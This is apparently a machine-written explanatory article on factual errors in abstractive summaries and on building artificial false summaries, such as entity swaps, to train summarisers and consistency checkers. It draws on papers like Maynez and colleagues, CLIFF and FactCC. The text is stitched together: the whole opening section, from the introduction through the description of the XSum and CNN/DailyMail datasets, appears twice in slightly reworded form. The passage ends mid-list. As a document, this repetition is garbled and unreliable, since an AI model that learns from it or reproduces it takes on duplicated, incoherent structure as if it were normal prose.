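# Entity swaps and other artificial errors for training summarisation models to stay factually consistent

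## Factual errors in machine-written summaries and why ordinary training permits them

Automatic summarisation aims to shorten a text while keeping its main content. An extractive summariser copies whole sentences from the source document, while an abstractive summariser writes its own. Abstractive summaries can be shorter and sound more natural, but they can also contain factual errors. These errors are often small, such as a wrong name, place, number or date in a fluent sentence on the right subject.

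One way to reduce such mistakes is to produce them deliberately. Researchers take a correct summary and replace a name in it with another (an entity swap), or have a language model rewrite it to be false. They then train the summariser to favour the correct version, or train a separate checker to tell true summaries from false ones. This is necessary because summarisers don't reliably learn accuracy from the hundreds of thousands of human-written summaries they are trained on, partly because of the training objective and partly because of the summaries themselves.

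Before London's 2016 mayoral election, the BBC reported that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament, had won his party's online primary and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes summaries of this article from several summarisers of the time. Three of them are fluent and on topic but factually wrong. In one, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" was elected mayor. Another called Khan a former mayor of London. A third described a Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin, who does not exist, bidding to become Labour's candidate.

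### Agreement with the source and truth in the world

A summary is factually consistent when it agrees with its source document, so a summary that repeats an article's mistake is consistent but untrue. Much of the literature calls this property "faithfulness" and uses "hallucination" for any passage that the source does not support, including correct facts added from elsewhere.

Maynez and colleagues sorted hallucinations by where the material comes from, and most later work has kept their terms. Intrinsic errors misuse information from the source, while extrinsic errors add information that the source does not contain. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), a paper about training summarisers on false summaries, gave its annotators an example of each. In the first article, Isis Academy, an Oxford school named after the local stretch of the Thames, rebranded because of the militant group Islamic State.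 A summary described it as a school named after the group. This error is intrinsic because the summary uses only information from the article but connects it wrongly. In the second article, kidnappers seized Khalil Dale, a British aid worker, in Quetta and later killed him. A summary called the killers "Islamist militants". This error is extrinsic because the article does not identify them that way, and Wikipedia does not settle the question either.

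The same summary placed the killing in Pakistan. The article never mentions Pakistan, but Quetta is a Pakistani city. Cao and Wang put content that is missing from the article but confirmed by Wikipedia in a separate category, world knowledge. Maynez and colleagues count it as extrinsic hallucination and then ask whether it is true. "Extrinsic" therefore covers more in Maynez and colleagues' paper than in Cao and Wang's, which matters when comparing their percentages. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) makes this distinction for single names, with separate labels for factual and non-factual hallucinations.

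Researchers disagree on whether a summary may add true information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they make the summary better. Vectara, which ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material, tells each model to use only the passage, and "Pakistan" is at best doubtful under that instruction. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking against the source alone is unfair to human writers, because they more often add context on purpose, while models' additions are more often fabrications. On a dataset of science news, human-written summaries scored below the average of five language models when checked only against the source, but their scores recovered when the check also used outside knowledge.

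If training on false summaries treats every name unsupported by the source as an error, it will push the model away from some correct names.

### What cross-entropy training rewards

An abstractive summariser is a neural network that reads the document and then writes the summary one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Much of the research on artificial errors uses two models, BART and PEGASUS, which learned general language patterns from large collections of text. Researchers then fine-tune them on pairs of an article and a reference summary, the summary that a dataset supplies as the target. The fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss:

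$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *x* is the article, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t* of the reference, *y<sub><t</sub>* are the reference tokens before it, and *T* is the length of the reference. The loss is low when the model gives each reference token a high probability.

The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gives the reference token. Suppose the reference for the Dale article places his death in "Pakistan", and the model gives this word a probability of 0.6. The loss at that position is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. It is the same whether the other 0.4 is on "Quetta", which would be fine, or on "Afghanistan", where Dale had once worked, which would be false. Training does lower the probability of "Afghanistan" as it raises that of "Pakistan", because the probabilities must add up to one, but the loss doesn't penalise "Afghanistan"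 more than "Quetta" for being false.

The sum also weights every token equally. In a 25-token summary, the place name accounts for only one or two terms, and a model can lower its loss a good deal by getting better at predicting articles, prepositions and the stock phrases of news prose. The formula does not measure whether the finished sentence agrees with the document, and training never includes a false summary labelled as false. Cao and Wang argue that this kind of training does not guarantee that a model will distinguish references from incorrect outputs. Maynez and colleagues similarly note that a text can contradict its source and still be quite probable under the model.

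During training, the model predicts each word from the reference's earlier words, but when it writes a summary it has to rely on its own earlier words, including any mistakes. Cao and Wang examined the probabilities that fine-tuned models assigned to proper names and numbers. The first token tended to have a lower probability when it belonged to an extrinsic error, while later tokens inside an error had high probabilities. In a sentence about "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City", the opponent was wrong, and its first token had a probability of 0.10. "Wayne", which was correct although the article did not supply it, had a probability of 0.92. The model's probabilities therefore carry some information about which additions are wrong, but cross-entropy training does not use it.

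The training objective is still compatible with accuracy. A model that perfectly reproduced the distribution of reference summaries would make only the errors found in those references. Real models fall short of this, and the references themselves are a large part of the problem.

### The references in XSum and CNN/DailyMail

Two English news datasets dominate this research. XSum contains 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary, split into 204,045 for training, 11,332 for validation and 11,334 for testing. CNN/DailyMail is larger, with 287,227 articles for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing. Its summaries are longer and closer to the wording of the source, so a model can do reasonably well by copying phrases from the article. Many researchers chose XSum because copying fails there.

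## Factual errors in machine-written summaries and why ordinary training permits them

Automatic summarisation turns a long text into a short one that keeps its main content. Extractive summarisers copy whole sentences from the source document, while abstractive summarisers write new ones. Writing new sentences allows more compression and more natural prose, but it also allows factual errors. These errors are often small, such as a wrong name, place, number or date in a sentence that reads well and has the right subject.

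One way to reduce factual errors in summaries is to create them deliberately for training. Researchers take a correct summary and replace a name in it with another (an entity swap), or have a language model rewrite it so that it becomes false. They then train the summariser to favour the correct version, or train a separate checker to tell true summaries from false ones. Researchers do this because summarisers do not reliably become accurate by learning from hundreds of thousands of human-written summaries, partly because of the training objective and partly because of the summaries themselves.

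Summarisation models can write fluent, on-topic sentences that get the facts wrong. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) shows how several models summarised a BBC article published before London's 2016 mayoral election. The article reported that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament, had won his party's online primary and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. In one summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. Another called Khan a former mayor of London. A third described a nonexistent Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, as bidding to become Labour's candidate.

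### Agreement with the source and truth in the world

A summary is factually consistent if it agrees with its source document, even when it repeats the source's mistakes. A summary that adds a correct fact from elsewhere goes beyond its source. Much of the literature calls consistency "faithfulness" and calls any passage that the source does not support a "hallucination".

Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations into intrinsic errors, which misuse information in the source, and extrinsic errors, which add information that the source does not contain. Cao and Wang (2021) gave their annotators an example of each in *CLIFF*, a paper about training summarisers on false summaries. An Oxford school called Isis Academy, named after the local stretch of the Thames, rebranded because of the militant group Islamic State. A summary described it as a school named after the group. This error is intrinsic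 because the school, the group and the change of name all come from the article, but the summary connects them wrongly. Another article was about Khalil Dale, a British aid worker whom kidnappers seized in Quetta and later killed. A summary described his killers as "Islamist militants". This error is extrinsic because the article does not identify them that way, and Wikipedia does not confirm it.

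The same summary placed the killing in Pakistan. The article never mentions Pakistan, but Quetta is a Pakistani city. Cao and Wang use a separate category, "world knowledge", for content that is missing from the article but confirmed by Wikipedia. Maynez and colleagues count such additions as extrinsic hallucinations, then ask whether they are true. Their definition of "extrinsic" is therefore broader than Cao and Wang's, which matters when comparing the two papers' percentages. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) uses separate labels for names that are factual and non-factual hallucinations.

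Researchers have not settled whether a summary may add true information that is missing from the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they make the summary better. Vectara, a company that ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material, tells each model to use only the passage and not its own knowledge. Under that instruction, adding "Pakistan" is at best doubtful. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) object that checking against the source alone is unfair to human writers, who more often add context on purpose, whereas a model's additions are more often fabrications. On a dataset of science news, human-written summaries scored below the average of five language models when the check used only the source, but their scores recovered when the check used outside knowledge.

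Training on false summaries will push a model away from some correct names if the procedure treats every unsupported name as an error.

### What cross-entropy training rewards

An abstractive summariser is a neural network that reads the document and then writes the summary one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Much of the research on artificial errors uses two models, BART and PEGASUS, which learned general language patterns from large collections of text. Researchers then fine-tune them on pairs of an article and a reference summary, the summary that a dataset supplies as the target. The fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss:

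$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the article, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the reference, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the reference. The loss is low when the model gives each reference token a high probability.

The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gives the reference token. Suppose the reference for the Dale article places his death in "Pakistan", and the model gives this word a probability of 0.6. The loss at that position is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. It is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to "Quetta", which would be fine, or to "Afghanistan", which would be false even though Dale had once worked there. Training does make "Afghanistan" less likely, because it raises the probability of "Pakistan" and the probabilities must add up to one, but the loss doesn't penalise "Afghanistan"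 more than "Quetta".

The loss also weights every token equally. In a summary of 25 tokens, a place name accounts for only one or two, and the rest include articles, prepositions and stock phrases of news prose. A model can lower its loss considerably by predicting those better. The loss does not measure whether the finished sentence agrees with the document, and training never includes a false summary labelled as false. Cao and Wang argue that such training does not guarantee that a model will distinguish reference summaries from incorrect outputs. Maynez and colleagues add that a text can be inconsistent with its source and still be quite probable under the model.

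During training, the model also predicts each word from the reference's earlier words, but when it writes a summary, it predicts from whatever it has already written, including its mistakes. Cao and Wang found that in fine-tuned models, the first token of a proper name or number tended to have a lower probability when it belonged to an extrinsic error. Later tokens inside an error had high probabilities. In a sentence about "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City", the opponent was wrong, and its first token had a probability of 0.10. "Wayne", which is correct although the article did not supply it, had a probability of 0.92. The model's probabilities therefore carry some information about which additions are wrong, but cross-entropy training does not use it.

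The training objective is still compatible with accuracy. A model that perfectly reproduced the distribution of reference summaries would make only the errors that appear in the references. Real models fall short of that, and the references are a large part of the problem.

### The references in XSum and CNN/DailyMail

Most of this research uses two English news datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. XSum contains 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary, split into 204,045 for training, 11,332 for validation and 11,334 for testing. CNN/DailyMail is larger, with 287,227 articles for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing, and its summaries are longer and closer to the wording of the source. A model can do reasonably well on CNN/DailyMail by copying phrases from the article. Copying fails on XSum, which is one reason Maynez and colleagues chose it for their study.

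The XSum summary is the sentence that the journalist wrote to introduce the article, and the dataset uses only the rest of the article as the source. A journalist who gives a full name or a year in the opening sentence has no need to repeat it later, so the source may lack it. For 500 test articles, Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators read each article with the outputs of four summarisers and the journalist's own sentence, and mark every unsupported span. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three marked at least one word.

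| Who or what wrote the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy source words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer with pretraining | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| BBC journalists (the references) | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

More than three quarters of the references contain something that the article does not support. The journalists' additions are presumably true, so Maynez and colleagues did not fact-check them. They did have annotators check the models' hallucinations, with access to Wikipedia and Google Search, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The models seem to have learned to add detail as the journalists do, but without the knowledge that made the journalists' detail correct. Cross-entropy training on XSum therefore encourages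 unsupported content as well as permitting it. If the training articles resemble the 500 in the sample, most of the targets contain words that no reader could derive from the source, and training raises the probability of those words along with the rest.

Intrinsic errors need another explanation, since the models made them at more than twice the journalists' rate. Maynez and colleagues attribute them to the models' poor understanding of the document as a whole.

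*FEQA* (2020) reports that models trained on CNN/DailyMail wrote significantly more faithful summaries than models trained on XSum, and that two of the XSum-trained systems made errors in more than half of their sentences. Human judges also agreed with each other less about the XSum summaries. The unsupported references complicate any method that trains on true and false pairs, because the reference normally serves as the true one.

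### How often summarisers go wrong

Cao and Wang counted the errors in summaries by BART and PEGASUS before trying to reduce them. They took 150 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail and one summary per article from each model, for 600 summaries in all. Two fluent English speakers marked intrinsic errors, extrinsic errors and world knowledge, and discussed their disagreements after every 50 samples. On a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect, their agreement was 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail. This is modest, and another pair of annotators would probably have marked many of the spans differently.

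On XSum, 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's contained at least one extrinsic error. PEGASUS's lower rate may be partly because it was trained on more text. Comparing these rates with the 64.1% for the 2020 pretrained model is less reliable, because the 2021 count excludes additions that Wikipedia confirms. Extrinsic errors were more common than intrinsic ones on both datasets. Over 55% of the intrinsic errors contained a named entity, which is some evidence that swapping names imitates a real failure.

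These figures are historical, because most people who want a summary now ask a general-purpose language model, which may never have trained on XSum's references. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had four small open models summarise articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark the spans inconsistent with the source. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, was unfaithful in 17% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries and 25% of its XSum summaries. For the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 1B, the rates were 64% and 70%. Even in the larger model's unfaithful summaries, the marked tokens made up only about 8% of the text on CNN/DailyMail and 12% on XSum, so such errors add little to a training loss summed over every token.

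Larger commercial models also make errors, though the rate depends heavily on how errors are counted. Vectara has each model summarise more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and reports the share of summaries that its own detection model flags. When the company launched this version of its ranking in late 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Several more capable models did worse, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all above 10% and Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6%.

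Xia, Batorski and colleagues published the largest count from 2026 in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. In February and March, they collected 41,331 news summaries from the web browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, and had GPT-5.5 check them sentence by sentence. The articles supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted the remaining 14.7%. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences (88.3%) and Chrome the lowest (76.6%). In a closer reading of 90 summaries, most of the faults were loose wording or added context that tended to be accurate. Less than 1% of sentences were outright inventions.

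Errors look rarer when counted by sentence than by summary. The 90 summaries averaged almost ten sentences each. If the 2.5% of sentences with contradictions were spread at random, a ten-sentence summary would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one. The true share of summaries with a contradiction depends on how the contradictions cluster.

Liu and colleagues had crowd annotators rank human-written summaries against those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, without knowing which was which. The annotators preferred the human summary in 66% to 90% of pairings, depending on the model. The human summaries scored higher on faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which readers preferred model-written summaries to the standard references. The two findings need not conflict,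 because the 2026 comparison used five other datasets and so does not show that the references in XSum are good.

### How researchers measure consistency

ROUGE, the oldest of the usual scores, compares a summary only with the reference summary, not with the article. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. A wrong name removes only a match or two. The sentence that wrongly named "Nigel Goldsmith" as mayor of London scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, well above the same model's average of 30.0 over the 500 articles.

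The other automatic measures compare the summary with the source:

- QuestEval generates questions from both texts. A question-answering model answers the summary's questions from the article and the article's questions from the summary, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two results. It therefore reflects how much of the article a summary covers as well as whether the content is right.
- FactCC is a classifier, trained on artificially corrupted sentences, that estimates whether the source supports the summary. Researchers use its output as a score.
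- AlignScore comes from a model that estimates how well the information in one text matches the information in another. Here the two texts are the summary and its source.
- G-Eval prompts a GPT model to reason step by step and then to rate the summary. For this purpose the relevant rating is the one for consistency.

Human annotators usually either mark the false spans in a summary, as in the counts above, or rate it as better than, equal to or worse than the output of an ordinarily trained model. Cao and Wang had judges rate factual consistency and informativeness separately, because leaving information out of a summary can keep it free of errors. The work is slow and expensive, so the samples are small. Cao and Wang used 100 articles from each dataset.

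## Swapping entities, numbers and dates

An entity swap replaces a name, number or date in a correct sentence with a different one and changes nothing else. Researchers label the result as false and train the model on it as a negative sample. A program can make hundreds of thousands of these samples because nobody has to write or check them. But a swap doesn't always make a sentence false, and without a human check, the wrong label can go unnoticed.

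### The steps of a swap

The procedure starts with a source document and a sentence that agrees with it, usually the reference summary.

1. A program called a named-entity tagger finds the names, numbers and dates in both texts. It gives each a type, such as person, organisation, place, sum of money or date. Most of the researchers below used the tagger in spaCy, a free software library.
2. The program picks an entity in the summary, often at random.
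3. It picks a replacement from a pool of candidates, such as the other entities in the source.
4. It puts the replacement where the original stood.
5. It checks that the new summary is false, or at least that the replacement differs from the original.

In symbols, let $S$ be the summary, $D$ the source document and $E(S)$ the entities in the summary. For each entity $e$, let $C(e, D)$ be the pool of permitted replacements. The swaps that a rule allows are then

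$$N(S, D) = \{\, S[e \to e'] \;:\; e \in E(S),\; e' \in C(e, D),\; e' \neq e \,\}$$

where $S[e \to e']$ is the summary with $e'$ in place of $e$.

Published rules differ mainly in the pool $C$. The last condition requires only that the two entities differ, which in practice usually means that their strings differ. Training requires a stronger condition, that the source does not support the new summary. If the source does support it, the swap has produced a mislabelled negative, and training penalises the model for a true statement.

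### Which entities can replace which

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) used swaps to train the FactCC classifier in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They corrupted random sentences from news articles rather than reference summaries, because summarisers at the time mostly paraphrased single sentences or short passages. A sentence copied from an article always agrees with that article, so this method avoids the unsupported claims common in XSum's reference summaries. But it never produces a sentence that combines facts from several parts of the article, as summaries often do. Kryściński and colleagues also paraphrased the sentences by translating them into another language and back. They used these paraphrases both as true examples and as further sentences to corrupt.

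Their rule sorts entities into two groups, one for names of people, places and institutions and the other for dates and all other numbers. Any entity can replace any other in its group. A sentence that began "Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said on Monday" therefore became one about "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A model could reject this without reading the article, since cities don't coach football teams. Changing a "$12.6million lien" on a house to a "$3.45million lien" makes a better test, because only the article shows which sum is right.

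The code that Kryściński and colleagues released is stricter than the rule in their paper, as it swaps dates only for dates and other numbers only for other numbers. Its instructions recommend properly capitalised text because the tagger relies on capitals to distinguish, for example, the town "Reading" from the verb "reading".

Another of FactCC's corruptions swaps a pronoun for one of the same kind, changing "his estranged wife" to "your estranged wife". A separate corruption adds or removes "not" after an auxiliary verb, changing "Snow was predicted" to "Snow wasn't predicted".

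Cao and Wang's version, SwapEnt, corrupts reference summaries and is more restrictive, since the replacement must come from the source and have the same type as the original. It swaps each entity in the reference once. This produced 438,003 negatives for XSum, about two per training article, and between five and six per article for CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries are longer. SwapEnt needs no trained model apart from the tagger.

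Cao and Wang illustrate SwapEnt with a reference summary about a short-eared owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" and now recovering, according to the RSPCA, an animal charity. The tagger marks Flintshire as a place, and the program replaces it with another place from the article, Bettisfield. In the negative sample, the owl is "found emaciated in Bettisfield" and the rest of the summary is unchanged. To corrupt "RSPCA" as well, SwapEnt would need another organisation from the article.

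Some evidence suggests that matching types helps. Rajagopal, Shakeri and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation improves Factuality of Abstractive Summarization*, compared unrestricted and type-matched swaps on the same data. In their example, an unrestricted swap changed "Philip", the name of an injured bus driver, to "US Chamber of Commerce", while a type-matched swap changed it to "Norton". They trained a summariser on the correct and corrupted summaries together, adding the instruction "generate a wrong summary" to the input for the corrupted ones. They then used a second model to judge whether each summary sentence followed from the article. On XSum, the share of sentences that did rose from 10.2% without any swaps to 10.8% with unrestricted swaps and 11.9% with matched types. On CNN/DailyMail, it rose from 61.0% to 62.3% and 63.9%. The differences are small but in the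 same direction on both datasets.

### A worked example

Consider an invented news item:

> Leila Marsh gave £40,000 to Harwick Library on 3 May. The money will go towards a new roof, which the manager, Tom Reid, expects to cost £65,000. Work starts on 12 June.

The reference summary is "Leila Marsh gave Harwick Library £40,000 on 3 May." It contains four entities, and SwapEnt's rule gives the following.

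| Entity | Type | Others of this type in the source | Corrupted summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila Marsh | Person | Tom Reid | Tom Reid gave Harwick Library £40,000 on 3 May. |
| Harwick Library | Organisation | None | No swap possible |
| £40,000 | Money | £65,000 | Leila Marsh gave Harwick Library £65,000 on 3 May. |
| 3 May | Date | 12 June | Leila Marsh gave Harwick Library £40,000 on 12 June. |

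All three corrupted summaries are false but read naturally. A model has to identify who gave the money, how much she gave and when, because the wrong details also appear in the article.

FactCC's two broad groups would allow ten swaps in the same sentence. Each of the two names could become either of the other two names in the article, which makes four swaps, and the sum and the date could each become any of the three other numbers or dates, which makes six. Three of the ten are in the table. Most of the other seven are absurd, such as "Leila Marsh gave Harwick Library 12 June on 3 May", but one, "Leila Marsh gave Tom Reid £40,000 on 3 May", is the sort of mistake a summariser might make, and a strict rule about types excludes it.

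*FactPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022) uses a rule between the two. It puts dates and times in one group, sums and other quantities in another, and all remaining names in a third. This rule allows six swaps here, including the one in which Reid receives the money.

### Replacements from inside and outside the source

Every false summary in the table contains an intrinsic error, because its names and figures all come from the article. If the program took a name from another article and wrote "Anita Cole gave Harwick Library £40,000 on 3 May", the error would be extrinsic. The pool from which the program draws replacements therefore determines which kind of error the negative samples contain.

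SwapEnt makes only intrinsic errors, although Cao and Wang had found extrinsic errors to be more common. Cao and Wang used language models to produce extrinsic errors, but swaps can produce them too if the pool of replacement entities is large enough. Rajagopal and colleagues drew replacements from the whole training set and excluded any entity that appeared in the current article. Wan and Bansal built one version with replacements from the article and another with replacements from elsewhere in the training set. In their example, the swap puts either "Manuel Pellegrini", whom the article mentions, or "Wenger", whom it does not, into a summary about the footballer Arteta.

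In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also used both pools, for summaries of hospital records and of chemical and biomedical papers. The entities in these texts include diseases, chemicals, tests and treatments, so the researchers needed taggers trained on medical and scientific text.

A pool can also combine the two. In *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization on Customer Feedback*, Liu, Sun and Gao (2021) first looked for a replacement entity of the same type in the customer's message. If there was none, they picked one of the 50 most frequent entities in their dataset. One customer had praised a shop's cheese and complained about its milk, so "Milk delivered is expired" became "Cheese delivered is expired". In the library example, this fallback would supply a replacement for "Harwick Library", which SwapEnt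 cannot replace.

The table compares the main rules.

| Work | Text corrupted | What can replace an entity | Where the replacement comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryściński and colleagues | Sentence from the source | Same group: names, or numbers and dates | Source |
| Cao and Wang (SwapEnt) | Reference | Same type | Source |
| Liu, Sun and Gao | Reference | Same type where the source has one | Source, otherwise 50 frequent entities |
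| Rajagopal and colleagues | Reference | Any type, or same type | Other training examples |
| Wan and Bansal | Reference, after repairs | Same group: names, quantities, or dates and times | Source, or other training examples |
| Adams and colleagues | Reference | Same type | Source, or the whole dataset |

Wan and Bansal compared the two pools and found that neither was consistently better. On XSum, an automatic detector found errors in 59.3% of summary sentences before they added swaps to the training data. Training with replacements from the article reduced this to 57.6%, while outside replacements reduced it only to 59.1%. On Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, outside replacements did better, reducing the rate from 22.3% to 20.9%, compared with 21.5% for replacements from the article. On WikiHow, which contains how-to articles, neither pool changed the rate by more than 0.1 points.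 Wan and Bansal suggest that names from the article make harder negatives, but that Gigaword and WikiHow documents contain too few entities to supply them. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Some methods take their replacements from the reference summary itself. *CONFIT* (2021), which deals with summaries of conversations, describes swapping the nouns in a reference summary with each other. "Anna paid Ben" becomes "Ben paid Anna", which is wrong about who paid whom. Swapping doesn't always create an error, though, because if "Anna met Ben" is true, so is "Ben met Anna".

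### Swaps that leave the summary true

An entity swap can produce a true sentence when an article uses two names for one person. If the library article later calls the donor "Mrs Marsh", a program that compares strings treats "Leila Marsh" and "Marsh" as different people and may swap one for the other. "Marsh gave Harwick Library £40,000 on 3 May" then enters training labelled as false. Rejecting swaps between names that share a word prevents this, but discards valid negatives in which two relatives share a surname. This check also misses nicknames, stage names and titles such as "the prime minister". A more thorough filter would link each name to a database entry and reject replacements with the same entry. One of the taggers that Adams and colleagues used links chemicals and diseases to identifiers in a large medical vocabulary, so two names for one drug can share an identifier.

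Sometimes a sample's label depends on how consistency is defined. If an article says only "Arteta", a summary that says "Mikel Arteta" adds a correct first name. Wan and Bansal call this a hallucination, and they screened their human judges to make sure they did the same. Cao and Wang would count it as world knowledge. A negative sample that differs from the reference only by adding a correct first name is therefore labelled correctly under Wan and Bansal's definition, but training on it penalises a summary that Cao and Wang would accept.

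SwapEnt's "false" summary replaces Flintshire with Bettisfield, a village in that historic county that now belongs to the neighbouring county borough of Wrexham. If someone found the owl in Bettisfield, the summary is true, and more exact than the reference. If the article mentions the village for another reason, perhaps because the owl's rescuer lives there, the summary is false. Cao and Wang print the example without the article, so readers can't tell whether the summary is true.

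Replacing a place with a larger one that contains it normally keeps a statement true, and replacing it with a smaller one inside it may do so too. Requiring the same entity type doesn't prevent this, because spaCy uses one type for towns, counties and countries. A program could reject these swaps by checking a gazetteer, a list of places that records which areas contain them. Rajagopal and colleagues deliberately replaced common nouns with more general terms, such as "bus driver" with "vehicle operator", and labelled the result a "general" summary, not a wrong one.

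A swap can leave a sentence true even when the replacement comes from outside the article. The article about Khalil Dale, for instance, mentions Quetta but not Pakistan. A rule that excludes only entities in the article could therefore replace "Quetta" with "Pakistan" and label the result false, even though Quetta is in Pakistan.

If the summary has "a dozen volunteers" and the article has "12", a swap can replace one expression with the other without changing the meaning, because they differ as strings. The same can happen with "£40,000" and "£40k". Converting every number to a standard form before comparing catches these cases. Rounding is harder to handle, since an article can give the same sum as both "£39,800" and "about £40,000". Dates are harder still, because the program needs the article's publication date to work out whether "last Tuesday" is 3 May.

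*Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2024) leaves out quantities, dates and times because writers can express them in so many ways ("15:00" and "3:00 PM", for instance). The omission matters little there, because the method does not create false summaries. It makes the same name change in both the article and the summary, so that the two still agree, to train the model to follow the article over what it learned earlier. Leaving out numbers would be a more serious limitation in a method meant to prevent wrong sums and dates.

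Song and colleagues also used a filter that could apply to any kind of entity. They ranked the candidate replacements by the probability that a language model, given the article, assigned to the first token of each at that point in the summary. They then discarded the top 2% to make sure that the replacement changed the facts. A high-ranking candidate can be another name for the right answer, but it can also be a plausible wrong answer. The filter removes both, so it also discards hard negatives, which are false summaries that the model rates about as likely as the correct one.

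*CO2Sum* (2021) takes the opposite approach to get hard negatives. It replaces important words in the reference with words from the article that have similar embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words). Words with similar embeddings often have similar meanings, so this method risks replacing a word with its synonym.

Swapping one person's name for another's can leave a summary true if both people did the same thing. Suppose that, in the library article, Priya Shah also gave £40,000 on the same day. Replacing "Leila Marsh" with "Priya Shah" then produces a true summary. Comparing the names can't reveal this, because it depends on what the article says about each person. Such cases are common in news stories with lists. If three ministers signed a treaty, a summary that names one of them stays true when that name is swapped for another signatory's.

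A second model can filter out corrupted summaries that the article still supports. But this model makes its own mistakes, and if it was trained on unfiltered swaps, it may have learned to label such summaries false. Taking the replacement from outside the article is safer in this respect. An article that never mentions Anita Cole, under that name or any other, cannot support the claim that she gave the library money.

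Another option is to change more than one entity. Adams and colleagues set a swap rate, the share of entities to replace, to either half or all. If each swap had an independent 10% chance of leaving its part of the summary true, three swaps would leave the whole summary true only once in a thousand times. But the chances are not always independent. If Shah gave £5,000 on 9 May, replacing the donor, the sum and the date could by chance produce an accurate account of her gift. Changing more entities also makes the result easier to recognise as false.

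A reference summary may contain an error before any swap is made. Suppose the library summary wrongly says that Leila Marsh gave £50,000. Changing her name to Tom Reid produces a summary with two errors, which is correctly labelled false, but training still treats the faulty reference as true. Changing the sum can do more harm. The article contains two sums, £40,000 and £65,000, so a random choice has an even chance of picking £40,000, the correct figure. The program would then label the corrected summary as false and use the wrong one as the positive sample, which would teach the model to prefer the error.

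This matters most for XSum, because so many of its references contain unsupported details. Wan and Bansal therefore repair references before swapping anything. Their program looks for entities in the summary that don't appear in the article. If the article contains only part of a name, the program keeps that part, so "Mikel Arteta" becomes "Arteta". Otherwise it deletes the entity along with the words that depend on it. Deletion alone would change 75% of XSum's training summaries. After the repairs, the program swaps only entities that the article contains, so a swap can't accidentally replace an unsupported entity with the correct one.

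The repair matches names, so it misses a reference that puts a name from the article in the wrong role. It can also damage the grammar. One XSum reference said that the British cyclist Becky James had won an Olympic silver medal, and after the repair it began "Won her second Olympic silver of Rio 2016", with no subject. Rajagopal and colleagues instead removed any XSum summary sentence containing an entity missing from the article. This keeps the remaining sentences grammatical but leaves fewer examples to train on, because an XSum summary is a single sentence and removing it removes the whole example.

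## False summaries written by language models

An entity swap can't give a summary the wrong verb or add an event that never happened. If the library article says that work on the roof starts on 12 June, no swap will produce a summary in which the builders have already finished. Researchers have found several ways to make language models write false summaries like that. But a model that fills a gap or shortens a text often writes something true, so a method needs to find and discard the true results. Only some of the methods below have a filter for this.

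### Filling a gap without seeing the article

BART learned language partly by restoring text with pieces missing. Cao and Wang use this ability in a strategy called MaskEnt.

1. The program takes a reference summary and replaces one named entity with a mask, a token that stands for missing text.
2. BART, with no fine-tuning on summaries, reads the masked sentence and fills the gap. It does not see the article, and it can put several words where the mask was.
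3. The program collects three versions for each entity.
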